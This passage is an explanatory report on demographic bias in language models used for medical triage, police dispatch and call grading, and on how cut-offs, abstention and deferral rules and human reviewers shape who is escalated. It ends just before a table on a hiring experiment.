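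The gaps on mental health were far larger, from 2.2% for Gemma 2 9B to 25.0% for Qwen 2 72B. Across the models, Omar and colleagues estimated that recommended assessments increased by about 32% for LGBTQIA+ patients and 41% for unhoused patients. They acknowledge that some of this may reflect real differences in how common depression is, but such differences hardly justify a psychiatric assessment for a strained back. Extra assessments aren't clearly a benefit, because they can stigmatise patients and lead staff to attribute physical illnesses to mental causes.

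While Omar and colleagues looked at one characteristic at a time, Lee and colleagues combined sex with race. They took real records from a Boston hospital and gave each patient 12 identities (two sexes by six racial groups), which made 2,280 versions. Seven models then assigned each version a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

For identical symptoms, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a difference of two-thirds of a level. Claude 3 Sonnet put Black women first, at 2.52, and white and Asian men joint last, at 3.10. Lee and colleagues' figures show white men last in only three of the seven models, although their text says this happened in all of them. In Llama 3.1 70B, one of those three, the first and last groups differed by 0.06 of a level.

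Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, showed no significant effect of sex, race or their combination. OpenAI built o3-mini to reason before it answers, and when the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the gap between its most and least favoured groups shrank from 0.66 to 0.23. The test covered only 205 patients, so the exact ranking of the twelve identities deserves little weight. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that all language models reproduce the familiar disparities. Three of these models rated women as more urgent than men, while DeepSeek-V3.1 more often gave women the less urgent level in the gender-swap audit described earlier.

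Aljohani and colleagues found that large size and medical training did not stop open models from changing their answers when the researchers added a race or language to a case. MedGemma 27B (text version), which Google adapted for medicine, changed its answer in 72% of cases, mostly by more than one level. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 53%. The steadiest model, which changed its answer in under 5%, was a small one that the researchers had further trained on triage cases, many of them labelled with nurses' decisions. The researchers warn that it may have picked up the nurses' biases. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in only 26% of a second set of cases, written in the style of a training handbook, so the rate depends heavily on the cases as well as the model.

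All of these tests name the group outright. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Ethan Zhang instead tested 32 circumstances, such as insurance, missed appointments or a recent release from jail, and wrote one favourable and one unfavourable sentence about each. He added these sentences to 220 hospital records and asked GPT-4o-mini for a triage level. The average level differed significantly between the two sentences for about three-quarters of the circumstances. In other cases, mentioning the circumstance shifted the triage level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or not.

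Arrival by ambulance was one of the details that led the model to rate cases as more urgent. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than equally ill Black patients. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of urgency will therefore tend to favour white patients even when race isn't mentioned. A test that changes only the patient's race will miss this, because the way the patient arrived stays the same.

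This was a small study of one model, and some of the sentences contained medical information. The uninsured patient, for instance, had put off care because of the cost, and someone who has waited may well be sicker. An ambulance can also be a fair sign of urgency. The study still usefully demonstrates how a proxy can work inside a language model.

Liu and colleagues found similarly mixed results in Chinese. When they varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 19 standard cases, the models ranked the most likely diagnosis differently in 11 of them, mostly with no group consistently doing better. But the models referred ethnic-minority, uninsured and low-income patients to other hospitals more often. Liu and colleagues read this as a possible refusal to treat, though a referral can also be an escalation to better care.

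### Police calls and the problem of ambiguity

In emergency dispatch, escalating a case can bring help to a caller and armed officers to a suspect at the same time. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls. In five pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name, and in another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man. The other five swapped a man for a woman. The researchers instructed 11 models to judge only the incident and assign each call one of five priority levels from a scale that US dispatch centres use, running from OMEGA (no officer needed) through ALPHA, BRAVO and DELTA (officers needed immediately) to ECHO.

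The researchers ran every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, varying small phrases at the start and end of the call, which produced 19,800 answers. They scored the levels from 1 to 5.

The details made almost no difference in six of the calls, all of which described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. The models assigned DELTA whoever the suspect was, and the average size of the shift was 0.015 of a level. In the other nine calls, which included a man loitering near a monument and a bag left in a subway station, the average was 0.207. Every shift of half a level or more occurred in these nine calls.

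Guey and colleagues appear to have divided the calls after seeing the results, so the contrast is less of an independent test than their statistics suggest. But there is a simple reason to expect it. Suppose a model gives DELTA a probability of 97% for a stabbing, and some detail about the suspect lowers that to 96%. The model still answers DELTA. For the man at the monument, the model might be split 52% to 48% between BRAVO and ALPHA. A shift of the same size in log-odds would make that about 45% to 55%, and the call would drop a level. If this is right, the association is also present in the clear calls but is too weak to change the answer.

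People also find ambiguous calls harder to classify. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers classified 93% of in-progress incidents correctly but only 83% of the rest. An agency that tested a model only on clear-cut emergencies could find no bias and then use the model on ambiguous calls, where bias is most likely.

The direction of the shifts is harder to explain. When a Muslim-coded man left the bag in the subway, the average priority rose by 0.39 of a level in English, with nine of the eleven models raising it. When a Muslim-coded man stood near the monument, the average fell by 0.23. Two models accounted for most of that fall. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowered the call's priority by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin.

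Race showed the same kind of reversal. The priority rose slightly in English, by 0.12, when a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar was described as Black, but it fell by 0.22 when a man who had followed the caller home was described as Black. A model that merely exaggerated stereotypes would have raised both. The lower priority means slower help for the frightened caller. Guey and colleagues suggest that tuning against racist answers may have overcorrected, but their data can't settle whether it did.

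Gender worked more consistently. Where the victim's sex made a difference, the models gave women higher priority than men.

The choice of language changed which kind of detail mattered most. The table shows the average size of the shift, ignoring direction.

| Changed detail | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
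| **All calls** | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the gender effect roughly doubled in Mandarin and the race effect halved. An audit in English alone would have found a larger effect for race than for gender, while one in Mandarin would have found gender well ahead. The data mostly show a change in the size of the bias, although Guey and colleagues write that its direction inverts between the languages. Averaged over the models, nine of the 15 calls shifted the same way in both languages, three showed no shift, and three reversed. One of the reversals, a bicycle theft, was too small to distinguish from zero in either language. The Mandarin versions also had Chinese street names and institutions, so the comparison is partly between two settings.

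The average shift differed between models by a factor of about eight, from 0.033 of a level for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

### Grading the people who answer the phone

Contact centres check whether their staff handle calls properly, but human reviewers typically check less than 5% of calls. A language model can grade every call. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on this task with 3,000 real transcripts. The researchers work for Observe.AI, a company in the contact-centre business, and won't release the transcripts.

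The models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed a detail that should not affect the answer. They changed the name John to Sathya or Daniel to Imran, added a phrase such as "Inshallah", mentioned that the employee used a screen reader, or made the employee's wording more formal. They used another model to check that the edited conversation still had the same meaning.

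Between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Larger and more heavily tuned models flipped their verdicts less often, but the most accurate models were not reliably the most consistent. Adding a linguistic or cultural cue to a changed name makes the test closer to real speech than changing the name alone, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report that such cues were a persistent source of bias.

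Telling the model about the employee's past performance produced the highest flip rates, up to 16.4%. An organisation's past bias can therefore affect a general model's grades even if nobody trained the model on the organisation's records. If a prejudiced supervisor gave someone poor marks last year and the software includes those marks in the prompt, they can lower the new grade.

A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show who gets lower grades. The grades feed into pay and promotion, so an employee would most want to know the direction.

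### From a changed answer to a harmed person

None of these studies measured harm. They used invented or edited cases, and the models' answers did not affect anyone's care. In a working system, the model would receive messier notes, the organisation would write its own instructions, and a nurse or dispatcher might overrule the answer. Lee and colleagues call their work an early, pre-clinical evaluation. Researchers would have to follow real patients to find out whether a shift of a fraction of a level delays treatment.

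Some of the shifts may also be right. Aljohani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave a more urgent level in 33% of cases when the note mentioned concerns about safety at home, and many doctors would want such a child seen quickly. Sex can also be relevant to a diagnosis. Lee and colleagues assume that the triage level should never depend on sex or race because the official triage guidelines contain no rule that bases it on either. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a test, but it is not a medical finding.

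A model can give the same answer regardless of a patient's race or gender and still be wrong. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a counterfactual test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. The test used 60 medical scenarios under 16 conditions each, producing 960 answers. The patient's race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, according to the study's abstract as reprinted by Medical Brief. But the system sent 52% of true emergencies to a level of care that was not urgent enough, according to the abstract on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's page for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The finding on race and gender is also uncertain, because the study had too few answers to rule out differences large enough to matter clinically.

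The age of the models also limits these findings. The nine models in the first version of Omar and colleagues' study, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 or earlier. So do most of the models in Lee and colleagues' paper, which came out in June 2026. The dispatch audit used newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be more or less biased than those tested, given how much even models of the same generation differed. Guey and colleagues have published their calls and code, so a police force can run the same test on any model it is considering buying.

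## How cut-offs and confidence rules decide who is escalated

Many of the shifts in the previous section were small, a fraction of a triage level or a few percentage points. How much they matter depends partly on where the organisation sets its cut-off.

### How a small score gap grows at the cut-off

Suppose a hospital scores two groups of patients, A and B, who are equally ill. In each group the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread. The model's only flaw is that it scores everyone in group B 0.3 standard deviations too low. This error is modest, since a randomly chosen patient from B would still score higher than a randomly chosen patient from A 42% of the time.

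If the cut-off is *c* standard deviations above group A's average, the hospital escalates these shares:

group A: 1 − Φ(*c*)

group B: 1 − Φ(*c* + 0.3)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The table shows what happens as the cut-off rises.

| Cut-off (*c*) | Share of A escalated | Share of B escalated | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 1.3 |
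| 1.28 | 10% | 5.7% | 1.8 |
| 1.88 | 3% | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.4% | 2.3 |

The ratio grows because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre. If the groups are the same size, then at A's average score there are about 1.05 patients from A for every patient from B, and at the 3% cut-off there are about 1.84. The error in the scores is the same at every score, so an auditor who compared only average scores would find a gap of 0.3 and might think it harmless.

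However, the number of people affected falls as the cut-off rises. With the lowest cut-off, 118 of every 1,000 patients in B miss out on help they would have received with a correct score, compared with about 15 with the 3% cut-off. But a hospital that escalates 3% of its patients is presumably reserving the help for those in most danger, so each of the 15 may lose more.

The same arithmetic applies to scrutiny. If a fraud model scores one group 0.3 standard deviations too high and flags 3% of everyone else, it flags 5.7% of that group. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. If high scores thin out more slowly than that, the ratio between the two flag rates grows less as the cut-off rises, or not at all.

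Patients from B who reach the cut-off tend to be sicker than patients from A with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues found in care management. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula for this difference when each score is the sum of true need, bias and random noise, and the groups are equally needy on average. The difference in true need at the cut-off is the gap between the groups' average scores multiplied by the score's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences in need. With a gap of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, patients from B at the cut-off are needier by 0.24 standard deviations.

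### Several stages in a row

A case often has to pass more than one stage of selection. A model may pick out a patient, a nurse may then confirm the choice, and a specialist may decide whom to admit. Suppose each of three stages passes 50% of the patients it sees from A and 38% of those from B. After two stages, 25% of A and 14% of B remain. After three, 12.5% of A and 5.5% of B remain. The ratio of A's remaining share to B's grows from 1.3 after the first stage to 2.3 after the third, even though the pass rates are the same at every stage.

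Real systems may compound less than this. If the second stage applies the same cut-off to the same score, it adds nothing to the gap. If the second stage measures need well, the gap narrows somewhat, because the group B patients who passed the first stage are sicker on average. Arbuzov lists compounding as one possible explanation for why women's share falls at each step of an academic career, but notes that the candidates' own choices also play a part.

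Testing each stage for fairness separately does not guarantee a fair system. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) showed this for systems with only two stages, using a standard called equal opportunity, under which people who deserve a good outcome should be equally likely to get it in every group. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 patients who need urgent care. Tested separately on all of them, a model and a nurse each pick out 50 patients from each group. In group A they pick the same 50, but in group B they agree on only 25. If a patient needs both to say yes, 50 people from A get urgent care and 25 from B.

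Extra stages protect people better against unwarranted scrutiny than against missed help. When the model that checks benefit advances wrongly flags an honest claimant, a DWP employee sees the request and can approve it. But a sick patient's file may never reach anyone who could notice that a hospital's model scored the patient too low.

### A fixed cut-off or a fixed number of places

Some organisations escalate every case above a set score, however many there are. Others have a fixed number of beds, investigators or appointments, and assign them to the highest-scoring cases. The same bias has different effects under the two rules.

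Among 1,000 patients from each group in the first example, a fixed cut-off at 1.88 escalates 30 from A and about 15 from B. With correct scores it would have escalated 30 from each, so B loses about 15 places and A gains none. If the hospital instead has exactly 60 places to fill, it goes further down the list and escalates about 40 patients from A and 20 from B. The ratio is still about two to one, but about ten patients from A now have places that should have gone to sicker patients from B.

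An error that affects everybody's score equally doesn't change a ranking. If a software update lowers every score by the same amount, the hospital with 60 places picks the same 60 people, while the hospital with a fixed cut-off escalates fewer people from both groups. In a simulation by Arbuzov, 100 candidates competed for 10 places while their average quality drifted without the organisation knowing. Ranking captured 96% of the quality that perfect selection would have captured, however large the drift. A fixed cut-off captured 85% with no drift and 64% with the most drift, mainly because places stayed empty. The simulation favours ranking because it counts an empty place as worthless. But a fraud team that must always open 60 investigations will investigate honest people in a month with little fraud.

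Ranking has another drawback when demand surges. If twice as many patients arrive for the same number of places, the score needed to get a place rises. If scores follow a bell curve, the ratio between the groups then grows, as in the table.

### Letting the model decline a case

Instead of forcing every case to one side of a cut-off, an organisation can let the model pass the doubtful ones to a person. This is called abstention. The model needs a measure of its own confidence, and a common one for yes-or-no decisions is

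confidence = ½ × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the answer it prefers. Confidence is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 1.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.99. The organisation sets a minimum. The model decides the cases above it, and a person decides the rest. In terms of the original score this amounts to having two cut-offs. The model might clear every case below 0.2, escalate every case above 0.8 and hand over those in between.

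Coverage is the share of cases that the model handles without escalating them. Raising the minimum confidence lowers coverage but usually improves accuracy on the cases the model still handles. This trade-off seems worthwhile, particularly in medicine, where mistakes can harm patients and a doctor is available to take the doubtful cases.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to show that this trade-off can be bad for some groups. The researchers took five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer, and looked at the people or items for which it doesn't. They trained ordinary models on each dataset, raised the minimum confidence step by step, and tracked accuracy for each group. The "worst group" in the table is the one for which the model was least accurate when it decided every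 case.

| Dataset | What the model had to judge | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the model abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Whether a person in a photo is blond | Sex | Fell |
| CheXpert-device | Whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lung | A tube or other device | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| Waterbirds | Whether a bird is a water bird | Water in the background | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
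| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | A mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | Words such as "not" | Rose, but more slowly than for other groups |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, abstention raised accuracy for every group. When the model decided only half the cases, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

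Some widening of the gap between groups might be unavoidable when one group starts out behind. To check this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical rule that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions across the groups at random. The models did considerably worse than this rule for the worst-performing group. The results were similar with a second measure of confidence, obtained by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied.

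### Why a model can be confidently wrong about a group

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on the X-ray dataset can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. When a patient has fluid but no tube, the model labels the X-ray normal with high confidence, and a rule that escalates only uncertain cases will not send the patient to a doctor. Jones and colleagues point out that patients with fluid but no tube matter most clinically, since they include people who have not yet been diagnosed or treated.

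The general explanation uses the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero and leaves the confident answers, both right and wrong. Accuracy on the remaining cases goes up only if abstention removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model decides only cases with a confidence of at least 1. The table shows the results for three invented groups.

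| Group's average margin | Accuracy when the model decides every case | Accuracy when it decides only confident cases | Share of cases it then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention helps the first two groups, though the gap between them grows from 24 points to 27. It harms the third, for which the confident answers are less accurate than the hesitant ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetrical margin distributions, more abstention steadily raises accuracy for groups the model gets right more than half the time and steadily lowers it for groups the model gets right less than half the time. In their real X-ray and bird datasets, however, the worst groups started above 50% but had lopsided margins, with a long tail of confident mistakes, and their accuracy first rose and then fell.

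If this explanation is right, it makes sense to fix the model before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group DRO, which minimises the worst-performing group's error instead of the average error. The groups then had much more similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstention improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at close to the rate of the imaginary even-handed rule. Small gaps remained on the X-ray and bird datasets.

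The method requires data on each person's group during training, though not afterwards. That is a serious obstacle for an organisation like DWP, which has usable data on only one legally protected characteristic of its claimants. The method also relies on correct labels, because equal accuracy measured against biased records does not remove the bias.

### Groups the model is unsure about

Low confidence causes a different problem, because the model escalates more of a group's cases when it is less sure about them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model is less sure about members of small groups because it has fewer examples to learn from, so a confidence rule makes it abstain most often on the smallest groups.

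This does not happen everywhere. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested abstention in models that predict how pupils will do on maths questions. When the models abstained on about 20% of cases overall, the rate was 19% to 22% for girls, boys and pupils who gave no gender. It varied more by age, from 15% to 18% for the younger year groups and from 22% to 29% for the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

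Language can produce a much larger gap. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open language models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Correct answers had higher confidence than incorrect ones 82% of the time in English but 60% of the time in the African languages, where 50% is chance. If a model declined the questions it was least sure of to keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

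Rescaling the confidence values, a common repair, did not raise that share because it keeps the cases in the same order, leaving right and wrong answers just as mixed up. Part of the difference may be because the questions were harder for the models in those languages, and Grimbly could not fully separate this effect from weaker confidence. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. But an advice line that used such a model under this rule would pass nearly every Yoruba or Swahili speaker to a person while answering English speakers at once.

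The choice of confidence measure also affects who is escalated. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image models on the water-bird photos, with a cut-off meant to let them answer 80% of cases. When confidence was the gap between the top two answers' scores, the share of cases answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. When confidence was the top answer's score alone, the shortfall was 4 to 6 points, but the models made somewhat more mistakes overall. On a second dataset, switching from the gap to the top score raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points. An organisation therefore has to test a confidence measure on its own cases.

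### Taking the reviewer's mistakes into account

All these rules look only at how sure the model is. Whether to hand over a case should also depend on how well the person receiving it will do. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer, which builds this into training. In ordinary abstention, training minimises

model's errors on the cases it decides + a fixed charge for each case it hands over

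In learning to defer, it minimises

model's errors on the cases it decides + reviewer's errors on the cases it hands over

Ordinary abstention, which escalates cases when the model is unsure, selects the same cases as a rule that also considers the reviewer's accuracy only if the reviewer is equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at spotting an unusual, unpigmented form of melanoma. Ordinary abstention would send these patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting it, they are better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a reviewer is biased against a group and the model is less so, the model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

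Learning to defer was tested on records of US criminal defendants and of patients, using simulated reviewers who had some information the model lacked. One reviewer was accurate, one was strongly biased, and one was erratic, with 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients flipped at random. Learning to defer gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than ordinary abstention. With the biased reviewer, the model counteracted the bias by handing over cases at different rates for the two groups being compared for fairness. With the erratic reviewer, it handed over more of the cases that the reviewer handled reliably. The erratic reviewer was less accurate overall than the model, but the two together did better than either alone.

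The method needs a record of when the reviewer was wrong, which organisations often lack. If the only labels are the reviewers' own past decisions, as with triage levels, the reviewers will appear to make no mistakes. The model would then learn to rely on them most in the cases where their judgement is least reliable.

It also treats the reviewer as fixed, although the hand-over rule can change how people judge. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three hand-over methods on chest X-rays, only 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over about 10% of all cases, they handed over 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. The doctor therefore sees an unusual mix of cases, in which this rare and dangerous condition is overrepresented.

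To test how such a pile affects people, the researchers asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 pictures of galaxies each into two types. Volunteers whose pictures were mostly of one type made more mistakes on that type than volunteers with an even mix. The researchers suspect that people start to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up, as pupils do in a multiple-choice exam. The size of the effect may not carry over from volunteers sorting galaxies to doctors. The study was also about types of case, not groups of people.

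Another approach limits hand-overs directly. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) let an organisation choose what share of each group's cases the model will decide. Among those cases, the model must give a positive answer equally often in every group. Their method finds the most accurate rule that meets both conditions. The rule hands over a case when its score falls within a band whose position and width differ between groups, so it is a form of group-specific cut-off. The method works on top of an existing model and needs no new labels.

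In Schreuder and Chzhen's experiments, a model that abstained on a moderate share of cases could meet the fairness condition without the usual loss of accuracy. Part of the difficulty moves to the people who decide those cases, and Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their approach assumes these people decide accurately and fairly. Equal rates of positive answers are also a questionable goal when one group needs more help.

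### Two tracks of treatment

Even if the people who decide the escalated cases are fair, abstention means that some applicants get a different kind of decision from others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) develops this objection for cases where a person always makes the final decision and the model only advises. Under what the paper calls selective abstention, the person sees the model's prediction only when the model is confident.

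In the paper's main example, two loan applicants are equally likely to repay, but the second belongs to a group with thin or patchy credit histories. The model's prediction for the first applicant has high confidence, so the loan officer receives it and decides quickly. Its prediction for the second has low confidence, so that applicant waits longer for a manual review, and the decision depends more on which officer picks up the file. Members of the second applicant's group are sent to manual review more often, even though nobody chose to treat them differently.

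Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions could be unlawful in the UK. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule counts as indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the organisation would have to show that withholding these predictions does reduce them and that a less harmful measure would not work as well.

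Sargeant and colleagues propose an alternative called selective friction, in which the officer always sees the prediction and a yellow flag appears when the prediction is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process, and the officer keeps whatever information an uncertain prediction contains. They think this is easier to defend in law, but they don't claim that it leads to better decisions. They worry most that when an uncertain prediction favours granting a loan, the officer will treat the flag as a reason to refuse. They cite research in which most overrides by lenders were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. Whether the flag helps therefore depends heavily on how reviewers respond to a score on the screen.

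The argument is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases, and no court has tested it. It is strongest where the manual track is slower or less consistent. In other settings people want to reach a person, and Sargeant and colleagues accept that in criminal sentencing an unaided judge is the normal standard and any algorithm has to be justified against it.

### What triggers the hand-over

Customer service is one of those settings, and the evidence on how its hand-overs turn out is unusually good. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly assigned some of the workers to supervise an AI system that handled simple, standard enquiries by itself. These workers could take over a chat at any time, and a monitoring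 algorithm also called them in when it detected a problem.

The AI system handled 11,069 chats under supervision. The researchers matched each with a similar chat that a worker without the AI had handled from start to finish. The table shows how the AI chats differed from their matches. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within a week.

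| Reason for the hand-over | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found that the request was beyond the AI | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected a frustrated or doubtful customer | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
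| No hand-over | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

When the AI had reached the limits of its ability, a worker who took over could rescue the chat, though this took some extra time. Takeovers worked much less well when the customer was already frustrated. They tended to come late in the conversation, and workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, though they showed about as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little hope of winning these customers back. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier, and the damage was smaller.

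The random assignment shows the AI system's overall effect, but it doesn't cover the comparison between triggers. Customers who became frustrated may already have had harder problems or shorter tempers, and matching can only partly correct for that. The system also dates from 2024, and a newer one might frustrate fewer people.

The finding means that the timing of a hand-over matters as well as the choice of cases. A rule triggered only by signs of distress may bring in a person too late to help. The experiment did not measure differences between groups of customers, so it can't show whether late hand-overs affect some groups more than others. They could if, for example, the algorithm were slower to recognise frustration in the way some groups write.

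## What human reviewers do with the model's score

When a model escalates a case, a person usually makes the final decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to a researcher quoted by the University of Washington (2025). The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect people from discrimination.

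Reviewers may catch the model's errors, since they often have information that it lacks, such as what a caller has just said. But they may also accept its score without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the Act's explicit mention of this bias. Reviewers may also override the model more readily for some groups than for others.

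Reviewers can correct many of a model's mistakes and still make the system less fair. Suppose a fraud model flags 20 honest claimants from group A and 30 from an equally large group B. If reviewers clear half of them in each group, 10 and 15 remain under suspicion, and B still has 1.5 times as many as A. If reviewers instead clear 60% in A and 40% in B, 8 and 18 remain, and the ratio rises to 2.25.

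### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that reviewers can use a score well comes from a county in Colorado. When someone there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report on the next weekday morning and decides whether to send an investigator, which happens for about 30% of reports. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with these teams from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The teams could see a risk score for a randomly chosen set of families and decided about the others without one.

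The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 past child-welfare referrals. They left out race, ethnicity and disability, and most of the model's predictive power came from the family's earlier contact with the agency. Foster care placement is itself an agency decision, so training the model to predict it could carry past bias into the score. The model also didn't use the new allegation, which the team could see.

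Workers could ignore the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Their training included examples of when to disagree with it. For instance, a family with no history might get a low score, but state law still requires an investigation if the report clearly alleges sexual abuse.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.068). An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets the standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index.

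Teams with access to the score seem to have chosen better among the reports, though they did not investigate more children overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, and on 6% when it didn't. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation: teams with access wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

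The score also seems to have reduced one racial gap. When teams did not see the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but when they saw it, the rates were similar. Grimon and Mills detected no resulting rise in harm to the Black children. But the trial included only 170 Black children, about 4% of the sample, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

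The evidence that the score narrows gaps in harm is weaker. When teams had no access to the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls did worse on the hospital index than other children. These gaps were roughly 50% to 80% smaller when teams had access, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which came from an error in how a statistical command handled the variables. The tool's main developer also helps to lead the research programme that includes the trial, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

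### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills could not legally let the score decide real cases, so they simulated a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They estimated how each child whose team did not have the score would have fared under this rule.

| | Workers investigated | Workers did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule would investigate** | Actual outcome | Actual outcome, improved by an assumed benefit of investigation |
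| **Rule would not investigate** | Actual outcome, as if the investigation had made no difference | Actual outcome |

The assumption in the bottom-left cell favours the rule, because some of those children may have needed the investigation. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the simulated rule when investigations were assumed to have the benefits Grimon and Mills consider realistic, though the difference could be due to chance. But the rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

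The researchers also asked whether the agency should have required workers to investigate the highest-scoring families. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Workers who saw the score were already identifying most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, so requiring investigations would have added little.

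These simulations test one score, which did not use the current allegation. A model that also used the allegation might do better without workers than this one would have.

### When people copy the model's bias

The Colorado workers used the score without simply following it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that participants in a hiring experiment followed the AI much more closely. They recruited 528 people online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth was an unqualified decoy, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

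The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and controlled how strongly these favoured one group. They based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked such résumés. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

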